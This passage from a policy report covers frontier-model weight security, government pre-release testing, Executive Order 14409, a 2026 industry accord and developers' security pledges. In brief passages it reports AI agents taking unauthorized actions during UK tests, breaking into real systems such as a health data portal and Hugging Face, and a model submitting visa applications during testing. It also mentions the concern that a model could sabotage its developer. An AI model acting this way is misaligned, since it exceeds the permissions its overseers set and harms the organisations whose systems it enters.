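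The risk to the weights depends on where the model runs during a test. There are three basic arrangements. The entries on responsibility below are inferences, because neither the companies nor the governments have published terms that specify who is responsible.

| | Remote access | Testing at the developer's offices | Transfer to a government facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could copy the weights | The developer's staff, or an intruder in its network | The same, plus a visitor who gets past internal controls | All of these, plus the facility's staff and anyone who breaks into it |
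| Who can keep a log | The developer, of every query and answer | The developer, of queries and of visitors' movements | The facility |
| Who would probably answer for a leak | The developer for the weights, the testing body for its accounts | Mainly the developer | The government for its copy |
| Public evidence | Fits the 2025 accounts best | No example in those accounts | Agreements support classified testing, but NIST has not said where the weights go |

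With remote access, testers send questions over a network and the weights stay on the developer's servers. Most of the 2025 work seems to have been done this way, since switching off account bans matters only if the testers were using accounts. This arrangement is the safest for the weights, but a hijacked tester's account would still be valuable because it could reach a model without its usual safeguards. UK AISI's results from December 2026 suggest how valuable. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, running without the normal safeguards, broke through a simulated company network in just over five hours. The test had taken UK AISI five months to build, but the network had no human defenders. A developer can close a hijacked account as soon as it notices the intrusion, but it cannot recall stolen weights.

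Governments have their own reasons to dislike remote access. A developer that logs queries learns the test questions and could train its next model on them, deliberately or not. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with the American center, made the related point that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. The problem is worse when the questions are secret. An official testing whether a model understands a particular weapon design, for example, cannot type that design into a private company's website.

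Testing at the developer's offices could solve part of this. Officials might bring their questions to a computer that the company has disconnected from its network, then erase the computer under both sides' supervision. The weights would stay in the building, but testers working there could overhear the training methods that are easiest to steal. The developer would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the computer while officials were using it.

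Transferring model weights to the government gives it the most freedom and the developer the least control. The weights may still be more secure in a facility built for nuclear secrets than they are at the company. In one precedent outside the testing agreements, OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientific research.

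A second copy of a model adds risk however well its holder guards it. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves have a 10 percent chance each year of stealing a model from its developer and, independently, a 2 percent chance of stealing a copy from a government facility. If the facility keeps its copy for a year, the chance of at least one theft rises to 11.8 percent. If it deletes the copy after 30 days, the chance is about 10.1 percent. Prompt deletion therefore removes most of the added risk, provided the developer can verify the deletion.

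CAISI's annual allocation is no more than a state might spend on a single SL4-scale attack. CAISI can rely on better-protected agencies for classified work, but it could hardly defend a collection of unreleased models by itself.

### The protections named in the executive order

Executive Order 14409 recognizes these risks in general terms. It called for a confidential framework under which developers can give officials access to covered frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order makes that access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Each requirement needs further rules before it protects anything.

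Confidentiality depends mainly on a signed agreement that specifies who may see the model and its documents, what they may do with them and when they must return or destroy them. Federal public-records law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets. An intellectual-property clause would also have to bar the government and its contractors from using a model's answers to train another model. Otherwise an agency could end up allowing models to be copied through queries, which it accuses Chinese companies of doing.

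A cybersecurity requirement means little unless it specifies a level of protection, and the order sets none. The parties could use RAND's scale and agree, for example, that a facility must meet SL4 before it holds any model weights. Insider risk calls for clearances like those of defense contractors' staff, but the Snowden and Martin cases show that a clearance is not enough. A sensible agreement would also limit the number of testers, require two people to approve any copying, and give the developer a record of each session.

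Criminal law supports these promises. Officials who illegally disclose trade secrets face up to a year in prison. Under the Economic Espionage Act, anyone who steals trade secrets to benefit a foreign government faces up to 15 years. Britain's National Security Act 2023 allows up to 14 years for a similar crime. These penalties may deter a tester from selling access, but they do much less to prevent an employee from leaving a password exposed, and prosecutors cannot enforce them against a foreign hacker who stays abroad.

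The order expressly creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer would need a contract or a constitutional claim to sue. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after explicitly promising confidentiality. The Court rejected the claim for data that Monsanto had submitted when no such promise applied. A developer should therefore get the promise in writing before it shares a model. Even then, compensation would go to the developer, not to people later attacked with the stolen model.

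The order's list of protections does not require the government to tell a developer quickly after losing control of a model or an account. A developer could reasonably ask for the same 72-hour notice that defense contractors must give the Pentagon.

### Leaks through partners and vendors

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has publicly reported leaking a developer's weights, but other partners have leaked weights. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the online forum 4chan, and Meta could not get them back. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. Mistral had watermarked that copy, which can help a developer trace a leak but not undo it.

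Both companies had given outsiders the model files themselves, and Meta had given them to many recipients. A government tester would hold fewer copies under stricter rules, so transferring a model to a secure facility is probably less dangerous than these cases suggest. They do show that when many people hold a copy, any one of them can make it public.

Suppliers have leaked other information. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI had kept confidential material from projects for Google, Meta and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken the names and email addresses of some of its business customers from Mixpanel, a company that analyzed its website traffic. The attacker got no models or conversations, but attackers could use such details to write convincing messages to people with more access.

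Developers cannot assume that a model is safe once the government takes charge of it, because federal agencies have failed to protect their own tools and systems. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the National Security Agency, whose director decides which AI models count as covered under the June order. Other attackers used one of the tools in the WannaCry ransomware outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals. In December 2024 the Treasury, which helps run the order's framework, told Congress that Chinese state hackers had gone through BeyondTrust, a supplier of remote-support software, to enter Treasury workstations that held unclassified documents.

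The model under test can also cause a security breach. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents had taken actions it had not authorized during its tests. Agreements that treat only people as insiders do not cover this risk.

### The White House and Britain's testers

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. For almost three years it hardly needed one, because the leading American developers let it test new models before release. That access became uncertain in September 2026, after the US government intervened.

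The administration had already begun to influence who could use new models. In June it placed an export control order on Anthropic, which withdrew its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reported that the administration then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, and that OpenAI agreed. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cited CNBC's sources, who said in August that the government was now deciding which organizations got early access, while the White House called participation voluntary.

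On September 1 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited set of American organizations. It did not give the model to UK AISI, which it had never before left out of pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had access to the model, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

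On September 24 Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint reported that a senior US official said the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet British testers received GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either officials had applied the policy unevenly or the US had finished testing the model first.

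The request's stated purpose was to secure American systems before foreign partners got the models. This is a serious reason, because a model that finds software flaws quickly gives an advantage to whoever uses it first. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* notes that the request followed several incidents in which AI agents had entered real computer systems without permission, including an Australian government health data portal. Having fewer testers also leaves fewer accounts to hijack. The drawback, which eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* described for Mythos 5.1, was that Britain could lose its chance to find problems in time for the developer to fix them before launch. The 2025 results suggest that American customers would lose out too.

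The administration reversed the request in October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters account of the Telegraph's report, dated October 11, said American developers could again give UK AISI early access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two press reports. The institute had been without access to Mythos 5.1 since September 1, so that gap lasted at least 40 days if the reversal ended it.

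Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome," according to The Indian Express. Later that month the government promised the institute another £120 million, AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. The funding can pay for better testers, but it does not require developers to give them access to models.

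The episode shows that a voluntary agreement can fail even when both parties want to keep it. Nothing in the reports suggests that OpenAI wanted to end British testing, and Anthropic said when it released Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to widen access. The companies had more to fear from the US government, which had used export controls against Anthropic three months earlier, than from the British government, which could not penalize them. A US request was probably enough because the companies knew what might follow a refusal. Unlike in the earlier environmental cases, where the threat of legislation led companies to join a voluntary program, the threat here came from another government and led them to withdraw.

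Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute would need legislation to stop depending on goodwill. They advise it to do more than early testing, for example by developing Inspect, its free testing software, which evaluators in the United States already use. A British law could require access as a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer under an American export order could not obey both governments. It would probably not sell the model in Britain until the United States lifted the order.

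## The confidential US testing framework and the White House accord of 2026

The American government gets early access to new AI models partly through a voluntary testing framework that it refuses to publish. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directed officials to design the framework with AI developers, and they finished it around the start of August. On September 29, Trump and executives of six technology companies signed a separate one-page accord on how the companies will control their own models. The accord is public, but no agency is responsible for checking whether the companies comply. Officials do examine models under the framework, but the public cannot find out what they look for or what they find.

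### Executive Order 14409

The order gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA sets the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet it. CAISI's separate testing agreements cover such risks.

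Under the text the White House issued, a developer may ask officials whether a model it is still building counts as covered. It may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. It may also work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the public release. If a developer shares a model with selected banks for two months before selling it widely, government testing could therefore begin three months before the public gets access. Being chosen as a partner also has commercial value, since early access to a model that finds software flaws lets a company repair its systems before attackers have a similar model. Anthropic had given its Mythos model to a small group that included banks and large technology firms, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company added 150 organizations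 on the day Trump signed the order.

The order rules out mandatory licenses or permits for new models, but it does not limit officials' existing powers under other laws, such as the export controls that the administration used against Anthropic that same month.

An earlier draft reportedly set the window at 90 days. Trump called off a planned signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If a company competing to release models finishes one every three months, a 90-day review takes up the whole interval between models, while a 30-day review takes up a third of it. The public cannot check the draft's wording because the government is withholding a version dated May 24.

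Developers bear the costs of preparing their models and of any delay, and the order offers them no money or legal protection. In return they get a say in the choice of partners, an official answer about whether a model is covered, and the goodwill of a government that can hurt them in other ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said at the time that safety frameworks should develop through democratic institutions, with "broad stakeholder input."

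### What the public knows about the framework

On August 3 the White House announced that the framework was complete but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials said they had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic. People familiar with the plan told Politico that it would cover only the top products of American developers and exempt cheaper software.

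Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and that the process was "productive." Outsiders know about that review only because he mentioned it. They cannot tell whether any developer has declined to take part, whether a review has led to a repair, or whether officials have met the order's conditions on confidentiality and insider risk while holding a model.

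### The case for secrecy

The White House argues that parts of the evaluation must stay secret because national security tests can contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A spokesperson also defended withholding unclassified material, saying "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

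Keeping the test questions secret has clear advantages. Developers could train their models on published questions, and a list of the hacking skills that worry the NSA would interest attackers. A published threshold would also encourage evasion, as when owners of large power plants divided their control networks to stay below a 1,500-megawatt limit. But developers have the most reason to evade the AI threshold, and the order allows officials to share their assessments with them. Semafor's *View* suggests a different reason for secrecy, that the framework mainly gives the government a head start on cyber offense and defense, which any government would want to keep private.

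The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington digital rights nonprofit, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Its representative Tim Harper told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that officials should hide details that would help an attacker, but argues that they have no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one.

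The critics have the stronger case on the definition of covered models, because it determines who must expect a review and is separate from the questions in the test. A small developer can ask whether its model is covered, but it cannot plan around a threshold it has not seen. Secrecy also favors companies that already know the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that developers of open-source models were largely left out when officials previewed the framework.

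Another worry is favoritism. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the framework's release, suspects that officials could speed up reviews for companies the White House likes, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*. The group has offered no example from the framework, but a judge has ruled that the administration acted unlawfully when it blacklisted Anthropic.

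### The accord of September 29

The accord, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," followed a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems. Trump signed it with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, did not sign.

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord at length. Each company promised four layers of control, and on December 3 the signatories and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates for putting them in place. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account of that meeting.

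| Layer | What the companies promised in September | Milestone set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop them from entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Confirm that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form the team by December 31 |
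| Outside auditor | Have an independent body assess the controls | Hire the auditor by December 31 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and see that problems get fixed | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 |

Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it imposes no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise compliance and names no auditors, as Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. That could create a legal problem, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Fear of antitrust suits could discourage the signatories from punishing a fellow signatory, as it did in the chemical industry.

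The December dates are an improvement because an outsider can now ask whether a company has hired an auditor. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement." But the companies will hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, so the auditors may at first have no agreed standards to audit against. The reported milestones also include no date for a finished audit and no promise to publish one.

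An internal team works only if executives listen to it. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that, on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity for months before its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A board committee could help, but less so at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the directors.

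None of the four layers addresses the theft of model weights. The accord mentions cybersecurity as something a model might threaten, so a company could keep every promise while a foreign spy service copied its weights. The voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in July 2023 were much looser about auditing, but they did include a promise to protect unreleased model weights.

### Ways to check a secret agreement

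The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. According to *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026), Protect Democracy requested the framework on August 7 and sued on September 1, calling the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime." Two weeks later it received 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found little in them beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions.

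On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the accompanying list, which includes a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models." Officials withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged discussions inside the government. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

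Some of these grounds look open to challenge. TecnoAndroid reported that the benchmark is classified but the framework is not. If only parts of the document are classified, the law generally requires the agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the classified parts. The privilege for internal discussions is meant to protect advice given before a decision, not the policy an agency adopts. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to extend that privilege to records that outsiders had exchanged with an agency to advance their own interests. If officials gave OpenAI and Anthropic the text, the privilege would be harder to claim. The judge can read the seven pages in private before ruling.

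FOIA requests can take years, however. A Cato Institute researcher recounts in the institute's *Why Is President Trump's DOJ Protecting Biden's CBDC Plan?* that he asked in November 2022 for a Justice Department analysis of a possible central bank digital currency. The department refused in 2025, and his lawsuit failed in 2026. The framework might change several times before Protect Democracy exhausts its appeals.

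GAO can examine secret programs because many of its auditors hold clearances. It could count the models that officials have reviewed and check whether the agencies protected them, much as it counted CISA's visits to infrastructure owners. But it has no general right to inspect a developer that takes no federal money. It can sue an agency for records unless the president or the budget director certifies that they contain privileged discussions whose release would seriously harm the government's work. Officials already claim that privilege for the framework. In 2002 a judge dismissed GAO's suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, which had met privately with energy companies.

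Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside each department, are better placed to find out how agencies handle the models. They could compare access logs with the list of approved testers and confirm that agencies deleted their copies. The NSA and the departments that carry out the order each have an inspector general, but the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House, does not. No single inspector could therefore follow the whole process. The heads of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments can also stop some audits on national security grounds, though they must tell Congress. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

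Closed briefings let members of Congress learn about a program without exposing it. The order does not require any, although MeriTalk reported that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, described intelligence leaders' cooperation on AI as constructive. However, members cannot tell voters what they hear in closed briefings. For years the intelligence committees knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that the public would be angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the law, but he could not reveal the interpretation. Most Americans learned of the program only when Edward Snowden leaked it two years later.

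Private auditors with security clearances could examine both the government's tests and a developer's response, then publish a short finding. No one is known to do this now. The accord's auditors will examine a company's controls over its own models, but they will not see the classified benchmark unless they hold clearances. The developers will also choose and pay these auditors. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, but checking whether a review happened and whether the developer acted on it would take far fewer people than repeating the tests.

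Delayed publication may suit the framework best. Once a model is on sale, officials could publish its name, the dates of the government's access, whether it crossed the threshold and whether the developer fixed what testers found. The test questions would stay secret. Disclosing that a model had crossed the threshold might attract thieves, but by then anyone could buy access and try its abilities. Since 2015, Congress has required similar disclosure about the surveillance court that approves wiretaps of suspected spies. The government must review the court's significant opinions for release and publish yearly statistics on surveillance.

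Publishing a yearly count of participating developers and completed reviews would cost little and reveal almost nothing about the tests. No public rule requires even that, and the administration has shown no sign that it will publish one voluntarily.

### Broken promises and the Federal Trade Commission

Because the accord is public, it may have some legal force. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Cato Institute), argues that public commitments could let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) punish AI companies that break them. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, which it defines as claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

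Safe Harbor is a good precedent. Between 2000 and 2015, it let American companies volunteer to follow European privacy principles, but the FTC treated false claims of membership as deception and brought dozens of cases. The wording of the AI accord also helps, because the companies said their controls would give customers and the public confidence in the technology.

The strength of an FTC deception claim would depend on what the company did. If a signatory hired no auditor but told customers that outsiders audited its models, the claim would be straightforward. If it hired an auditor two months late, the claim would be weak. If its board committee never met, the claim would be weaker still, because the company promised only to "aim" for a meeting. A company that openly withdrew from the accord would no longer be misleading anyone. Deception law can therefore require companies to be honest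 about a voluntary promise, but not to keep it.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It can obtain an order, often lasting 20 years, and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order about its privacy promises. An order would in effect turn the accord into a mandate for that company.

Officials would also have to want to bring the case. Duball reported that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation of leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that set the December milestones. He would therefore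 know when a company missed a date, but he might be reluctant to discredit an accord he helps run.

The task force has begun to make demands beyond the accord. In October it told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force took its first action because of an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The task force's power to punish a company that does not report incidents is unclear, though Baker Botts writes that the task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply.

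Securities suits are another route. Google, Meta and Nvidia are listed companies, and Anthropic has issued a prospectus for a share sale, so all four can face such suits if they mislead shareholders about their controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission brought one against the software company SolarWinds in 2023. A judge let it pursue claims about a security statement on the company's website, but the agency dropped the case in 2025.

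Because the framework is secret, the FTC and investors have much less basis for challenging a developer that leaves or violates it. A developer that has made no public claim about joining the framework cannot mislead customers by leaving it, and outsiders cannot compare its conduct with terms they have never seen.

### Bills that would make testing mandatory

Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write the rules, and the NSA would review models before their first release and again after substantial changes. According to MeriTalk, the bill would go well beyond the order.

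| | Framework under the order | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | The developer's choice | Required for covered models |
| Risks | Cyber capabilities | Cyber threats and chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
| Time allowed | Up to 30 days | 30 days, with a possible 30 more |
| What the developer provides | Access to the model | Access, plus information on training, safety tests and release plans |
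| After the review | No published duty to act | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations |
| If officials miss the deadline | The order is silent | The developer may release the model |

The last provision would spare developers the multiyear backlog that chemical plants faced when the government fell behind in reviewing their security plans. It would also let models through untested if the NSA had too few testers, so the strength of the mandate would depend on the NSA's budget.

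The bill concerns what a model can do once people use it, and according to MeriTalk it contains no standard for guarding the weights. A review just before release would also come too late to prevent theft during research or internal use. S. 5601, the Senate bill that would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report how they protect their weights, addresses theft more directly.

The FRONTIER Act, also before Congress, is closer to the accord. It includes internal risk management, corporate governance and independent outside evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Illinois already requires safety audits, and California has passed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors. A company that has hired auditors and formed a board committee would lose less from a federal law requiring both, and could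 gain if the law also bound competitors that did not sign. Chemical companies campaigned for their lapsed federal rules for similar reasons.

The November elections improved the bills' prospects, but not enough to make passage likely. Before the elections, House Speaker Mike Johnson dismissed an earlier House report on AI as "rendered obsolete" and called consensus "elusive," Duball reported. The new Democratic majorities will choose which bills reach the floor from January 3, but sponsors will first have to reintroduce theirs. Gottheimer has said lawmakers could act on national security and critical infrastructure early in the new Congress.

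Trump opposes federal AI legislation and would probably veto a mandatory review. Overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so supporters would need many Republicans besides Lawler. Attaching a review to the annual defense bill would make it harder for him to veto. From January, even if neither bill moves, Democrats can use committee subpoenas, which need no presidential signature, to demand the framework's text and the companies' records. The administration could resist in court, however, and the committees might have to promise secrecy to get the documents.

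## AI developers' own security pledges as costs rise

Neither the September accord nor the American AI Security Act would set a standard for guarding model weights, so their protection still depends mostly on AI developers' own pledges. Developers made the first of these pledges in July 2023, when keeping them required little more than good practice at any technology firm. The same companies now face moving to SL4, which would slow their research. The history of their pledges is therefore the closest thing to a direct test of whether companies keep voluntary security commitments as they become harder to keep.

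### The promises and their conditions

In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for proprietary and unreleased model weights. The text sets no level of protection, deadline or outside check, so a company could keep this promise by spending a little more than before. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI, made the same promise. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

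Anthropic had already published thresholds of this kind in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. In most of them, a company promises stronger protection once a model gains a certain dangerous ability. The company can therefore put off paying for strong security until it needs it, but must then pay just when a powerful new model is nearly ready to sell.

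Developers revise these frameworks often, so the table gives a date for each one. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's own label and differs from RAND's SL3.

| Developer and version | Protection promised for weights | Trigger | Dependence on competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | At least its existing ASL-3 controls; SL4 only as a recommendation to the whole industry | ASL-3 when a model could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons; SL4 when it could replace top weapons specialists or automate AI research | Promises to delay a model for safety only if it has a clear lead or if all its closest competitors have strong protections |
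| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" security controls, with no RAND level | A model rated High for biological and chemical risk, cyber risk or AI self-improvement | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | SL2 to SL4, as recommendations | SL3 when a model substantially speeds up AI research; SL4 when it can fully automate it | Adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same |
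| Meta, February 2025 | Access for a small group, with protection against hacking | A model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe | A rival model with the same ability could keep Meta's below the threshold |
| xAI, August 2025 | Enough to stop a motivated thief who does not work for a state | None; applies generally | None in the security promise |

None of these developers unconditionally promises to keep out a foreign intelligence service. In its framework, Meta also promises to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable." The pledge therefore includes the adoption condition set out earlier, because Meta need not provide protection that costs more than its business can bear.

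OpenAI's clause allows it to relax a requirement only after it confirms that the risk has changed, publicly announces the adjustment and judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. But OpenAI makes both judgments itself.

### What Anthropic protected in May 2025

Anthropic first had to act on an expensive commitment with Claude Opus 4, which it released on May 22, 2025. The company had not shown that the model could significantly help someone with a basic science education make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but it could not rule this out. Its policy therefore required it to treat the model as if it had crossed the policy's threshold.

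Anthropic had decided to add the protections before it knew whether the new model would need them. OpenAI took a similar precaution that July, when it applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT Agent without definite proof that the product had reached the threshold. Both companies therefore accepted some cost that they could have avoided by arguing that the safeguards were not yet required.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. To access model weights, employees must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their permission expires automatically. Company computers run only approved software. Changes to the most sensitive code need extra review.

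Another control, which Anthropic considered more experimental, limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights fill 2 terabytes, a thief who can send out 10 megabytes a second unnoticed needs about 56 hours to take them all. Limiting the flow to 0.1 megabytes a second would stretch the theft to about 231 days, giving the company more time to notice. Anthropic called its first version preliminary and thought it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

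Anthropic designed the ASL-3 protections to stop criminals, terrorists, activist hackers, corporate spies and state programs that attack many targets indiscriminately. The scope excluded states that specifically targeted Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. The standard covered only model weights, while a broader security program dealt with training methods.

Anthropic narrowed the standard on May 14, eight days before the release. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider, meaning anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer covered the employees best placed to steal the weights,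 whatever their motive. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop an employee with access, so ASL-3 was weaker than SL3 on this point.

Anthropic gave a reason for each threshold that called for ASL-3 security. It thought the danger from amateurs seeking weapons comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The few employees able to steal the weights would add little to that danger. For models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic worried mainly that the model would sabotage the company from inside.

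The argument about amateurs is reasonable, but it does not address a state that wants the model for itself and needs only one employee to get it. Given the timing, Anthropic may also have changed the wording because it could not have met the older version by launch day. Outsiders cannot tell, because the company does not appear to have published an audit of its controls against either version. The controls went somewhat further than the promise, since requiring a second approval hinders an insider acting alone. When it announced them, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defenses against more sophisticated insiders, and the first improvement it listed was reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

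Anthropic had also relaxed its policy in the months before. In October 2024 it removed a promise to protect models at the level below, ASL-2, against distillation, arguing that they were not yet dangerous enough to need it. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released Claude Opus 4 without meeting requirements it had earlier promised to meet. Anthropic had rewritten the policy before the release, so it did not violate the version then in force.

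### What Anthropic withdrew in February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a promise to protect model weights against states. The company was to meet its ASL-4 security standard, or a stronger one, before training or deploying a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. It never defined ASL-4 security in detail. For ASL-3, it had said that if it could not meet the standard for a model, it would stop training others at least as capable and, if no interim measure worked, delete the model's weights.

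The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on February 24 kept ASL-3 but withdrew the promise to go further alone. Anthropic now recommends protection at about SL4 for the industry as a whole. The company also dropped language saying it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to reach the highest levels alone, and Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that SL5 would probably require government help. Anthropic said it could have defined the next levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

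The policy adds a fourth argument, that if one developer paused development to build protections while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

Williams and Freund also report that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly measures or a pause. A pledge that gets more expensive as the danger increases can thus make a company less candid about that danger.

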